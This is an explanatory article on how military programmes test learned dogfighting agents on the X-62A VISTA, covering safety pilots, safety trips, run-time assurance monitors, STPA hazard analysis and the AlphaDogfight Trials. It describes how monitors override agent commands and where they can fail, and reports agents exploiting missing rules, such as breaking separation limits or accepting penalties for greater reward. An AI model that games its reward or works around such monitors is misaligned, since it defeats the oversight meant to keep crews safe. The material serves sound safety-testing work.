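# How military programmes test learned flight and combat software in aircraft: simulation, safety pilots and step-by-step flight trials

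## What is being validated, and how flight testing normally proceeds

Since 2019 the United States Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for long-range research, have trained neural networks to manoeuvre fighter aircraft in combat. They have flown the trained networks in a converted F-16, with pilots aboard who can take over. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of constants that are set by training. Engineers call the trained software that chooses the aircraft's manoeuvres an agent.

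Testers have to verify that an agent meets its specification and validate that it does what its users need. Both are harder than for ordinary flight software, because the agent learns its behaviour instead of having it written by programmers. In a DARPA video, Col. James Valpiani, then commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, called elements of machine learning "not fully understandable", as The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reported.

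### What an agent takes in and puts out

An agent turns one list of numbers into another many times a second. The input gives its own aircraft's speed, height, attitude and rates of rotation, and the opponent's position and motion. The output is a set of flight commands. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated contest that preceded the flying, agents moved a virtual stick and throttle (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022).

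In the real aircraft, the commands can be one level higher. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) connected their own safety software to the converted F-16. The software sent commands for roll rate (how fast the aircraft banks) and load factor (how hard it pulls, in multiples of gravity, or g), and lower layers of software worked out how far to move the control surfaces. With a throttle setting as well, these commands are enough for an agent to fight, since a fighter turns by rolling until its lift points the right way and then pulling.

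How much a test can show depends partly on how the software gets the opponent's position. In the simulated trials, every agent had perfect information, which DeMay and colleagues list among the trials' unrealistic features. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft, points out that the converted F-16 did not yet integrate real-world sensors, and that DARPA's teams had worked with a fixed set of observations and actions. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that by April 2026 agents aboard the F-16 were steering by live data from an infrared sensor.

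An autopilot only moves the controls until the aircraft holds the heading, height and speed that a person has picked. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which ran the trials for DARPA, built some of its practice opponents by adding hand-written combat rules on top of a controller like this. Under one rule, if the target was more than ten miles away at a relative angle below 60 degrees, the opponent flew straight at it at maximum speed. A more elaborate opponent first classified the state of the fight and then picked a strategy. For instance, it could slow down sharply when an aircraft closed in from behind, so that the pursuer overshot.

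An engineer can read such rules, list the cases and test each one. A learned agent may well brake in the same situation, but no line of its code specifies this, and nobody can look up the distance at which its behaviour would change.

These agents are trained by reinforcement learning, which is a form of trial and error. The agent acts in a simulator, which returns the new situation and a positive or negative reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make actions that led to reward more likely. After many rounds, the network has learned a policy, a mapping from situations to actions that collects a high total reward. DeMay and colleagues explain that dogfighting suits this method because a simulated fight runs much faster than real time and its fixed rules translate easily into a score. But a win or loss at the end of a fight gives the algorithm little to learn from. Engineers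 can add smaller rewards along the way, though these may encourage unintended behaviour, or they can start with easier tasks and raise the difficulty. The laboratory also trained each new agent against older copies of itself.

### How testers work through an envelope

Flight testers begin with the flight envelope, which is the range of speed, height and load within which pilots may fly an aircraft. They divide it into test points, each a planned manoeuvre or condition that yields data. For example, Singletary and colleagues had a pilot start just below 21,000 feet and try to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet that their software was meant to enforce. The pilot then tried to descend through a floor at 18,700 feet.

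Testers use an order called build-up, in which they fly the least risky test point first and move to the next only after good results. For example, they take an aircraft to its top speed in steps. Similarly, the first practice dogfights between an agent and a piloted F-16, in 2023, began with defensive manoeuvres and ended with nose-to-nose passes.

Before each step, engineers predict what the instruments will show. Thurling and Landers (2001), in *VISTA*, a briefing on the same converted F-16 two decades earlier, set out the routine for one common task, which was checking that the aircraft correctly imitated some other aircraft:

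1. The customer supplies recordings of how the imitated aircraft should respond to small, moderate and large control inputs.
2. Engineers compare the simulating model with those recordings, first on a computer and then on the parked aircraft.
3. A calibration flight repeats identical inputs in the air, and engineers lay the measured curves over the reference ones.
4. The customer and the operator agree that the model is good enough.

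The test plan also goes before a technical review board and a safety review board. A mismatch between prediction and measurement is useful as a signal to stop and find the cause before attempting harder flights.

In practice combat, human pilots also follow training rules that keep the mock fight survivable, such as a minimum separation between aircraft and a minimum altitude. DARPA's team judged its agents by the same rules. Testers can use them to pass or fail an agent without understanding its neural network.

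### Between the test points

No programme flies every combination of speed, height and load. If an aircraft responds as predicted at 2 g and at 4 g, engineers accept 3 g without much worry, and what entitles them to do so is physics. The flight model that Singletary and colleagues used describes the load factor with a single equation:

$$\dot{N}_z = \frac{1}{\tau_z}\,(u_z - N_z)$$

Here $u_z$ is the load factor that the pilot or the software commands, $N_z$ is the aircraft's actual load factor, and $\tau_z$ is a time constant. The actual load factor approaches the commanded one at a rate proportional to the difference between them. Once engineers have measured $\tau_z$, they can predict the response to every command in the region where the model holds, including commands that nobody has flown. Because the model is simplified, it predicts no overshoot, but in flight the load factor exceeded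 its limit by fractions of a g. This error is small and has a known cause, a lag in the actuators. An aircraft's behaviour can also change abruptly, for example at the stall. Engineers can use aerodynamics to predict roughly where this will happen, and they take smaller test steps near those points.

A neural network has no equation with one constant to measure. Many different networks would behave identically at two test points and differently in between. The function is usually continuous, so a small enough change in the input produces a small change in the output, but nobody knows beforehand how small the input change must be. A dogfight then magnifies the difference. If an agent breaks left when the opponent is slightly to one side of its nose and right when the opponent is slightly to the other, two fights that start from almost the same test point will be very different ten seconds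 later.

The number of possible situations makes this worse. The model above describes one aircraft with eight numbers, leaving out speed, so two aircraft need sixteen. Only their relative position and heading matter, which removes three. Trying a low, a middle and a high value for each of the remaining thirteen gives 3<sup>13</sup>, or about 1.6 million, starting conditions. The X-62A made 21 flights for DARPA's programme up to September 2023. Ordinary flight testing also has too many conditions to try, so it tests some and interpolates between them, but interpolation is less reliable for a learned agent.

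Engineers can partly fill the gaps by running the identical agent in simulation as often as they like, which they could never do with a human pilot. The results then depend more on sim-to-real transfer, meaning how far behaviour learned in simulation carries over to the real aircraft. Retraining is a further difficulty because it can change the network's output anywhere in the envelope, including at points an earlier version has already passed. A strict build-up would therefore start again with each updated agent. Hatch reported in *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA* (2023) that the test team sometimes flew updated agents within 14 hours.

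### The X-62A

The converted F-16 is the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat research aircraft that the Test Pilot School runs at Edwards Air Force Base in California. It first flew in 1992, and the Air Force redesignated it from NF-16D to X-62A on 14 June 2021 (Casem, 2021, *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A, paves way for Skyborg autonomous flight tests*). VISTA stands for Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft, though official pages vary the wording.

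VISTA was built to simulate other aircraft in flight. Its simulation computers take the pilot's stick movements, calculate how another aircraft would respond, and move the F-16's control surfaces to reproduce that response. It simulated the F-22 fighter in 1996 and NASA's X-38 re-entry vehicle in 1998, and it has let student test pilots feel how a dangerously bad aircraft handles. An agent fits into this arrangement easily. Que Harris, lead flight controls engineer for the aircraft at Lockheed Martin, explained in DARPA's video that agents send their commands as if to the simulated model of VISTA. They connect through a package called the System for Autonomous Control of Simulation, which the team added in the upgrade that began around the time the aircraft was redesignated.

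The aircraft is suitable for unproven software because it keeps its original flight control computer. The simulation system runs beside that computer, as Calspan, which helps operate the aircraft, explained in *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022). The safety pilot can disengage the experiment at any time, and automatic checks called safety trips can also disengage it. The pilot then flies the aircraft as an ordinary F-16. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every one of these tests had counted as "low risk", which to flight testers means no more dangerous than normal flying in an F-16.

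Thurling and Landers were already promoting this advantage in 2001. They described the simulation computers as not critical to flight safety, so engineers could change the software and be ready to fly in under an hour. They also listed "reduced verification and validation" among the benefits. With a pilot aboard, a project could also do without the flight termination system that an uncrewed test aircraft may need, and could expand the aircraft's flight envelope more aggressively.

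These safeguards protect the aircraft from the agent, but they do not certify the agent. A flight without incident is evidence about the agent, automatic checks and supervising pilot working together, and an uncrewed aircraft that later carries the same agent will lack at least the pilot.

### Who sits where

A test pilot is trained to measure how aircraft behave, and flies test points. An instructor pilot is qualified to teach and supervise others in flight. A safety pilot is assigned on a particular flight to watch the experiment and disconnect it if necessary. The same person can be all three. Thurling and Landers listed five "VISTA test pilots", four of whom had "instructor pilot" in their job titles, and Gray served as a safety pilot in DARPA's programme while he was chief test pilot.

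Official accounts of the agent flights mostly use the term "safety pilot", but sometimes "test pilot". Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, describes safety pilots who can independently disengage the AI, then calls them test pilots in the next sentence. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) also uses "test pilots" for those who disengage the AI. Neither article uses the term "instructor pilot".

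The person responsible for the aircraft sits in the back, with all the primary controls, and the person the 2001 briefing calls the "customer" sits in front. When Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode along on 2 May 2024, he sat in front with a safety pilot behind him, according to the Air Force News Service. FlightGlobal reports that a safety pilot is always aboard and that the dogfight trials had two, presumably one in each seat.

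### The ladder planned for ACE

Air Combat Evolution (ACE) is the DARPA programme that put dogfighting agents into the X-62A. It began with the dogfight because human pilots must master close-range manoeuvring before harder missions, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), which describes one of the competing agents. Under the original solicitation, the programme would move from simulation to small uncrewed aircraft, and then to full-size aircraft representative of those in service. In November 2020, DARPA expected to begin the small-aircraft flights within a year and the full-size flights in 2023, using L-39 jets with a safety pilot aboard (DARPA, 2020).

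The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA's Virtual Dogfights* reported a warning from Col. Dan Javorsek, the programme manager at the time, that earlier efforts had been brittle in the move to the real world because some solutions relied on digital artefacts of the simulator. The middle step, testing on a small drone, would have exposed this reliance at low cost and with nobody aboard.

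DARPA skipped the small-drone stage and went straight to the X-62A. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who ran the programme by then, said this saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The safety pilot and the independent flight controls had to make up for the missing step. Skipping it probably meant only a modest loss of evidence, because a small drone flies quite differently from an F-16 and good results would have carried over only in part.

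The main dates up to 2026 are these:

- **2019:** DARPA starts ACE.
- **August 2020:** The AlphaDogfight Trials end with an agent beating an F-16 pilot in simulation.
- **February 2022:** ACE has entered its second phase, and DARPA seeks a company to convert two more F-16s, as Military & Aerospace Electronics reports in *DARPA to outfit F-16D jet fighter with artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022).
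- **September 2022:** The X-62A flies with its new simulation software.
- **December 2022:** ACE agents control the X-62A in flight for the first time.
- **September 2023:** An agent in the X-62A dogfights a piloted F-16.
- **2024:** The combat demonstrations continue, and Kendall takes his flight in May.
- **February 2026:** The Aviationist reports tests of missile-evasion software on the X-62A.
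- **April 2026:** Agents using the infrared sensor fly 27 intercepts in eight flights.

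## Hazard analysis before the first flight

Before a test team flies anything, it writes down what could go wrong and how to prevent it. Engineers can do much of this before training the agent. They can work out on paper which limits the aircraft needs, who or what will enforce each one, and what happens if the enforcement fails.

Most teams find hazards by asking experienced people to think of them. They often edit a copy of the hazard report from an earlier programme that seems similar, according to Eisen's 2024 MIT thesis, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis as a Practical Tool*. An earlier report helps little with a neural network in a fighter, which has few precedents. Traditional methods also concentrate on parts that break, but software can cause an accident while every part works. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, describe a spacecraft whose software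 registered a landing too soon and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

### Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, step by step

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents of this kind. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies it to "Have Leash", a hypothetical Air Force Research Laboratory flight test. An agent would start at a distance from a piloted lead aircraft and fly the X-62A, or a similarly equipped Learjet, into formation with it. A safety pilot and a test engineer would be on board. The design also included run-time assurance, a separate monitor that changes any agent command that would bring the aircraft too close to the lead or across a geofence, the virtual boundary of the test area.

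The analysis has six steps:

1. Analysts list the losses that nobody will accept. Hobbs and colleagues list five: death or injury, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure of the mission.
2. They list the hazards, which are states that lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. Have Leash has six. The aircraft comes too close to another aircraft or to terrain, goes out of control, leaves its airspace, manoeuvres too violently for its pilot or structure, loses its test data, or fails to carry out the planned operation.
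3. They draw the control structure, a diagram with a box for everything that gives or receives commands and arrows for the commands and feedback.
4. For each arrow, they consider how a command could be unsafe. A controller can give it in the wrong situation, fail to give it, give it too early or too late, or keep it up for too long or too short a time. Each such case is an unsafe control action.
5. They write a causal scenario for each unsafe control action, explaining how it could come about.
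6. They write a requirement that would prevent the scenario or limit its effects.

In the Have Leash diagram, the agent sends its desired pitch, roll, speed and yaw to the run-time assurance monitor, which passes on either the same command or the nearest safe one. A second monitor operates a switch that connects the aircraft either to this command or to the safety pilot's controls. It gives the pilot control when the pilot asks for it or when the aircraft crosses a safety trip, such as a limit on load factor.

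Hobbs and colleagues filled in tables for eight of the 26 signals in their diagram. The tables contain 86 numbered requirements and, after merging repeats, 69 unsafe control actions. Of these actions, 42 concern messages from the lead aircraft to the wingman, and only four concern the agent's output. The imbalance is partly due to the work being, as the researchers describe it, unfinished, and partly due to the method. An analyst can go through the dozen or more fields of a position report and record how each could be wrong or missing, but cannot list what is inside the agent, which the diagram shows as a single box.

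Going through the arrows also led the team to add signals that show the pilot the agent's status and warn when the switch receives no command. The team noticed that a test point could start so close to the geofence that no monitor could keep the aircraft inside, so they called for a check in the cockpit interface before the settings reach the monitor.

### From one unsafe command to its requirement

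The first unsafe control action in the tables is a command from the agent that would bring the wingman too close to the lead. It creates the first hazard, loss of separation, which can lead to death, damage on the ground or the destruction of the aircraft. The causal scenario is that engineers trained the agent without considering safety constraints. For instance, an agent rewarded only for reaching its position quickly could learn to cut in close to the lead.

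The resulting requirement is that engineers must train the agent with penalties for breaking the safety-trip limits and a set of "soft" constraints, or train it with run-time assurance switched on, or both. Soft constraints are conditions that the aircraft should respect but may break briefly. One of them applies within 500 feet of the lead, where the wingman's nose should stay at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail. The separation is

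$$d = R\cos|\theta| - L_{\text{lead}} - L_{\text{wing}}$$

Here $R$ is the horizontal distance between the two aircraft's reference points, and $\theta$ is the wingman's angle off the lead's tail. The lead's length is measured from its reference point to its tail, and the wingman's from its reference point to its nose. Hobbs and colleagues use 25 feet for the wingman. If the lead's length is also 25 feet, a wingman 200 feet away at 60 degrees has a separation of 100 − 50 = 50 feet, which is the minimum. At 70 degrees and the same distance, the separation is only 18 feet. A simulator can calculate the separation at every step and subtract a penalty from the reward.

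An inspector can confirm that the engineers included the penalty in training, but this does not establish what the trained agent will do. The agent may incur a small penalty in exchange for a larger gain, and the penalty has no direct influence on situations that never came up in training.

The analysis therefore follows the unsafe command through the diagram to the run-time assurance monitor, which must correct it. The monitor could fail because it has the wrong position for the lead aircraft, so it must check whether its inputs are plausible and alert the pilot if they are not. The safety pilot must keep the lead in sight and should end the test after losing sight of it for too long.

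These barriers are not fully independent. The agent and both monitors get the aircraft's state from the same source, so one bad reading could mislead all three. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the pilot can also look out of the window. Safety therefore depends heavily on the conditions they assume: daylight and clear weather, with no adversary and no other traffic nearby except perhaps a photo aircraft. The lead flies a planned manoeuvre and deviates from it only within limits. Minimum and maximum altitudes rule out hitting the ground.

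The analysis covers only the time when the agent is switched on. It also assumes that a pilot or the ground crew will notice if conditions depart from the plan. This is the most doubtful assumption, because unnoticed changes often cause plans to fail. For flights at night or in cloud, the team would have to redo the analysis without visual observation, its best independent check.

### Have Raider, a test with a conventional controller

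The Test Pilot School had already tested an autonomous wingman in a project called Have Raider, using the X-62A, then known as VISTA. Engineers designed the wingman's controller with traditional control theory. Lockheed Martin's *Unmanned Military Case Study* describes the aircraft as a stand-in for an uncrewed one that had to fly in formation, follow routes and rejoin its leader. Lockheed Martin (2017) reported that a follow-up that year, Have Raider II, put the F-16 in "increasingly complex situations".

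Have Raider also allows a comparison between STPA and ordinary safety planning. The students who ran the test wrote an ordinary safety plan in about ten hours. Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, then spent about 60 hours writing a second plan for the same test with STPA, without first reading the students' safety measures. The students had identified one hazard, a mid-air collision, which could be caused by aircrew error, software error or loss of visual contact. Montes identified four hazards and 392 unsafe control actions. The STPA plan had 46 preventive measures, 28 of which were not in the students' plan.

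As one of the new measures, Montes required the pilot to read a keypad entry aloud to the safety pilot. The entry set how far below the lead the wingman should fly, and the display needed one more digit than pilots were used to. If the pilot forgot the extra digit, a planned buffer of 600 feet would become 60. This danger had nothing to do with how the aircraft flew itself, and a similar slip could happen with a neural network aboard.

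Montes developed the new planning format, so this was not a neutral trial. A longer list also does not prove that a test is safer, and this list was incomplete. The students had set a minimum height of 5,000 feet above the ground because some routes passed near mountains, whereas Montes set height limits measured only from sea level. Montes also acknowledged that knowing the wingman software better might have revealed more unsafe actions.

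Engineers can at least get this knowledge from the design of a conventional controller. The Have Raider software had no routine for a formation turn in which the lead turned towards the wingman. Montes learned of the gap and added a rule that the lead must not turn aggressively towards the wingman while the two flew side by side. To find a similar gap in a neural network, someone has to think of the situation and run the agent in it.

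STPA also gives no probabilities. The students rated a collision as "improbable" by judgement, not calculation, while Montes's plan gave no overall risk level. Hobbs and colleagues likewise leave open how often their monitor may miss an unsafe command or correct a safe one. A review board can use such an analysis to check that every known danger has a barrier, but not to find out how often the barriers will fail.

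### Javorsek's chart: when to fly what nobody can predict

Test teams still have to decide whether to fly. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), a briefing to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), offered a flow chart for this decision. Javorsek had managed ACE and, at the time of the briefing, directed US operational testing of the F-35.

The chart begins with whether testers can predict all of a system's outputs from the physics, either exactly or with Gaussian uncertainty, meaning errors that follow a bell curve. If they can, they may test. If they cannot, the system counts as complex, and they must determine whether they can bound its outputs "with physical certainty". To bound an output is to guarantee that it stays within some range, even if nobody knows where in that range it will fall. There are four possible results:

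| What testers know about the outputs | Decision | Basis for calculating risk |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable from physics | Test | Expected value: the probability of each outcome times its cost |
| Bounded, and predictable roughly or from assumptions | Test | The prediction and the bounds |
| Bounded but unpredictable | Test | The bounds alone |
| Not bounded | Redesign the system or the test | None |

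If nothing limits what a complex agent could do in the air, it goes back for redesign, even if it has behaved as expected in every simulation.

Learned agents count as complex systems because no physics-based model predicts their choices. Javorsek contrasted them with expert systems, whose rules engineers write by hand. Verifying an expert system is straightforward, but validating it is "unbounded", presumably because nobody can be sure that the rules cover every situation the user will meet. With deep reinforcement learning, validation comes through training, but verification is unbounded.

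The problem extends beyond learned software. Javorsek also compared the F-35 with the P-38, a Second World War fighter. Build-up worked for the P-38 because its subsystems were separate and its errors were Gaussian. It becomes "tricky" for the F-35, whose subsystems affect one another and whose errors are not Gaussian.

The type of error matters because testers rely on small errors during build-up to warn them of large ones. If errors follow a bell curve, one of more than five standard deviations occurs less than once in a million measurements, so a series of small errors is reassuring. But errors in the complex systems Javorsek describes can follow a power law, under which large errors are much more common. If the chance of exceeding a given size falls with the square of the size, an error ten times as large is only a hundred times as rare, and testers could easily complete a few dozen good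 flights without seeing one.

An agent's expected loss is the sum of $p_i L_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of each outcome it can cause and $L_i$ is the resulting loss. Nobody knows these probabilities, but if a monitor keeps every loss at or below $L_{\max}$, the expected loss cannot exceed $L_{\max}$, whatever they are. If the worst loss the monitor allows is a spoiled test point, the team can fly.

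This assumes that the monitor always works. If it fails with probability $q$, and the worst result is then a crash, the limit becomes

$$E[L] \le (1-q)\,L_{\max} + q\,L_{\text{crash}}$$

Engineers still have to predict $q$. This is easier than predicting the agent, because a monitor is conventional software with one narrow job, but it is demanding. Hobbs and colleagues wrote 16 requirements for the signal from their run-time assurance monitor, against five for the signal from the agent. One of the 16 guards against the monitor sending a speed in feet per second to a switch that expects knots, which would command the aircraft to fly about 69 per cent too fast.

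### Which outputs testers can bound

Bounding works best for the aircraft's own motion. The safety trips on the X-62A can monitor load factor, airspeed, angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and the movement of the control surfaces. A sensor measures each of these quantities, and physics limits how fast it can change, so engineers can calculate how early a monitor must act. The same applies to altitude and the edge of the test area. If engineers set the limits too tight, though, the monitors will keep interrupting the test and the team will learn little about the agent.

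Limits on individual quantities do not rule out every harmful combination of them. Hobbs and colleagues describe an agent that stays within all its limits but flies in a way that physically stresses the safety pilot, who is the last safeguard. The pilot then reacts too slowly or gives a bad command.

Separation is harder to bound because it depends on two aircraft. A wingman can be at a legal distance and still be closing too fast to avoid a collision, so the monitor has to predict future separation, which requires information about what the other aircraft might do. In Have Leash, the lead flies a planned manoeuvre, and another soft constraint keeps the closing speed below 10 feet per second between 300 and 100 feet. Closing that distance therefore takes at least 20 seconds, which is ample time for a pilot to step in. Two fighters approaching nose to nose at 400 knots each would cover the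 same 200 feet in about 0.15 seconds. No pilot can react in that time, so the limit has to take effect much further out.

The opponent in a dogfight also tries to be unpredictable. In practice combat, a monitor can rely on the other pilot to follow the training rules, which a real enemy would not do. The bound is therefore dependable enough for a test, but not physically certain, because it depends partly on how the other pilot behaves.

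Tactical choices are the hardest to bound. An agent may pick the wrong target, or press an attack when it should leave, without breaking any limit on speed, load or height. No sensor measures whether such a choice is bad, and often it becomes clear only later in the fight. Testers can bound the harm by flying without live weapons, so that a wrong shot produces only a simulated kill. This is enough to justify a test flight under Javorsek's chart. Once the aircraft carries real missiles, the harm is no longer bounded this way, and the case for using the agent depends on how well it chooses. Engineers have to run it through a great many fights to measure that.

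## Evidence from simulation

DARPA began counting simulated dogfights in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between eight teams' agents that ran from September 2019 to August 2020. By the end, the best agents could beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, but they used manoeuvres that no test team would have allowed in the air. Developers then had to train agents that won within the rules and find out how much of their simulator results would hold in an aircraft.

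### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The teams came from Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. They had less than a year to develop their agents, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator around JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates the forces on an aircraft and its resulting motion. Agents could send JSBSim's F-16 new commands for the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second.

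Nobody fired simulated bullets. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent within one degree of its nose at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, which describes Lockheed Martin's entry, gives the damage per second at a distance of $d$ feet:

$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

Damage built up twice as fast from 500 feet away as from 1,750. An aircraft lost if it took too much damage or went below 1,000 feet, a minimum altitude that pilots call the hard deck. If neither aircraft lost within 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

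APL gave the teams practice opponents of increasing difficulty. "Zombie" flew straight and level at a fixed speed, like a cruise missile. "Rosie" changed height and speed slightly on a timer, whatever the other aircraft did. "Bud" was the scripted opponent described earlier, and "AlphaMav0" was a learned agent.

Aviation Week's *DARPA* reported that the teams' agents struggled simply to fly at the first event, in November 2019. By the second, in January 2020, pilots thought they recognised basic fighter manoeuvres. The final took place online on 18–20 August 2020 because of the pandemic. An agent called Falco, from the small company Heron Systems, beat Lockheed Martin's agent by 16 kills to 4 in the last match between teams. Falco then won all five duels against an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the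 aircraft. It won mostly by turning straight at Banger and shooting from the front. Banger never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a US investigative news organisation. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0.

### How the agents learned to fight

APL trained an agent against older copies of itself, a method known as self-play, in a program called the Coliseum. Once the newest version wins a large enough share of its fights against the stored copies, the Coliseum stores a copy of it and training continues. The program rates every copy with the Elo system, which chess federations use to estimate players' strength from their results. It picks strong opponents more often than weak ones, but keeps some variety so that the agent does not specialise in beating one style.

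DeMay and colleagues combined self-play with curriculum learning, which starts with easier tasks. Each time the agent reached the target win ratio, the Coliseum moved it one step closer to the full dogfight. The researchers argue that a good curriculum can remove the need for reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards along the way. These rewards speed up learning, but they prescribe part of the solution, so the agent may never find a better one.

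Lockheed Martin's engineers relied on reward shaping because it let them build in fighter pilots' advice. Their agent, PHANG-MAN, had four neural networks, three of which could fly the aircraft:

- The **control zone** network learned to get into the region behind an opponent where nothing the opponent does can shake off its pursuer.
- The **aggressive shooter** learned to attack from any side, including head on, and to prefer close shots that do more damage.
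- The **conservative shooter** also attacked from any side, but valued shots from all distances equally and worked harder to avoid being shot.

A fourth network, the policy selector, chose ten times a second which of the other three should fly. The engineers trained each of the three flying networks for up to a month, froze them, and then trained the selector for up to a week. Against each practice opponent, the complete agent won at least as often as the best of the three networks alone.

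Heron trained Falco for about five weeks, through billions of simulated dogfights against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, said this variety enabled the agent to beat opponents it had never met, including Banger. He attributed its aim to smooth control. Falco sent commands about ten times a second, so it had to plan its path further ahead than agents that corrected themselves 50 times a second.

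### What five wins showed

Javorsek said that Falco had consistently beaten a human pilot "in this limited environment". One limit was that Falco had perfect information. APL designed Banger's virtual-reality display to convey the same information, but he had to read it from gauges and symbols while flying, whereas Falco received numbers it could use directly.

The Next Web (2020) reported that the simulated turns reached 9 g, but Banger, sitting in a chair with replica controls, felt none of that force. This spared him great physical strain but probably also removed sensations that help a pilot judge what the aircraft is doing. The rules favoured him in one respect, because he could learn during the event and the agents could not. In the fifth fight he took the combat down towards the hard deck and survived longer. This would have been a good plan against Heron's earlier agents, which had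 flown through the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations, but Heron had concentrated on removing that fault before the final.

Five fights are also a small sample. An agent with a 55 per cent chance of winning each fight would win all five about one time in twenty. The contests between agents provide more data. In the final event, Falco scored 213 kills against other agents and lost 16 times.

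Even thousands of wins would not have shown that Falco was safe, because the scoring ignored most dangers. In combat training, pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart and may not take gunshots at an angle of more than 135 degrees, where 180 degrees is head on. The simulation had neither rule, and Javorsek told Aviation Week that both aircraft "were violating routinely". Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision before it turned away. One of the four finalists crashed three times on the last day.

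The simulations also had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Training without a penalty for structural damage gives an agent no incentive to avoid it.

The missing rules also affected the contest. Banger said that years of obeying them had made him uncomfortable with flying where he might hit something or taking a nearly head-on shot, and that Falco exploited this. An agent that followed the rules would have to give up the shot that won most of Falco's fights. The 5–0 result is therefore weak evidence of how well such an agent would do, and developers had to measure its skill again.

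### Teaching agents the training rules

Developers can use a rule in the reward, where it influences what the agent learns, or in a test that the finished agent must pass. Lockheed Martin's design for the trials is a rare published example of a penalty in full. At a height of $h$ feet, the agent received

$$r_{\text{deck}} = -4\left[1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(h-1300)/20}}\right]$$

This penalty is almost zero at 1,400 feet, 2 points at 1,300 feet and nearly 4 points at 1,200 feet. It takes full effect about 200 feet above the hard deck, while the agent can still climb away.

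But the same reward gave the policy selector almost 5 points for having the opponent squarely in its sights at 1,500 feet, so shooting from a height of 1,100 feet still earned it about one point overall. Engineers can raise the penalty, but if they raise it too far, the agent may learn to avoid the fight.

To prevent overshooting, the design also penalised the control zone network for coming too close to its opponent, but only when it was behind. The two shooters, which had learned to attack head on, had no penalty for a near miss.

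Lockheed Martin's engineers tested 13 versions of the complete agent in 300 fights each and counted losses from breaking the hard deck separately. The first two versions lost five and seven fights this way, and the version entered in the final lost none. When an event does not occur in $n$ independent trials, the upper limit on its rate, with 95 per cent confidence, is roughly $3/n$. Zero in 300 is therefore compatible with one such loss per hundred fights, which would be far too many for an aircraft with people aboard. The uncertainty is larger than this calculation suggests, because the 300 fights used only 50 starting positions and three opponents.

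Johns Hopkins APL announced that it had extended the simulator after the trials to include missiles, pairs of aircraft and "safety considerations". It later built the training rules into the software that connects every team's agent to the X-62A. APL says it used this software to look for violations before Kendall's flight in 2024.

The most detailed public account of what an agent had to achieve before flight comes from Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, by an engineer at one of the companies that supplied agents for ACE:

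| Measure in simulation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Fights begun from an attacking position | Agent kills its opponent in more than 90 per cent |
| Fights begun from a defending position | Agent dies in fewer than 10 per cent |
| Safety violations | "Near-zero" |
| Minimum altitude | 10,000 feet |
| Minimum separation from other aircraft | 1,000 feet |

Shield AI also measured how smoothly the agent flew, how efficiently it used g and how accurately it aimed. The altitude floor is ten times as high as the hard deck in the trials, and the separation is twice what the usual training rules require. These margins allow for some error in how the simulator models the aircraft. Shield AI does not say how many violations count as "near-zero", which is the most important number for safety.

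A Pentagon statement quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* acknowledged that such evidence is statistical. It said the team had found ways to train and test agents for compliance with the flight envelope, collision avoidance and combat training rules "in advance of formal verification methods". Formal verification is mathematical proof that software meets a requirement in every case. Without it, developers can only count violations and decide when there are few enough. Valpiani said that flights began only after simulations had shown the agents to be routinely safe.

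### From simple simulators to the aircraft's own computers

Detailed simulators are slow. Lockheed Martin's engineers trained PHANG-MAN on a rented machine with 64 processors, which could run only 21 copies of the fight at once because JSBSim needed so much computing power. Developers therefore tend to test ideas in a simpler simulator and move the promising agents to a more detailed one.

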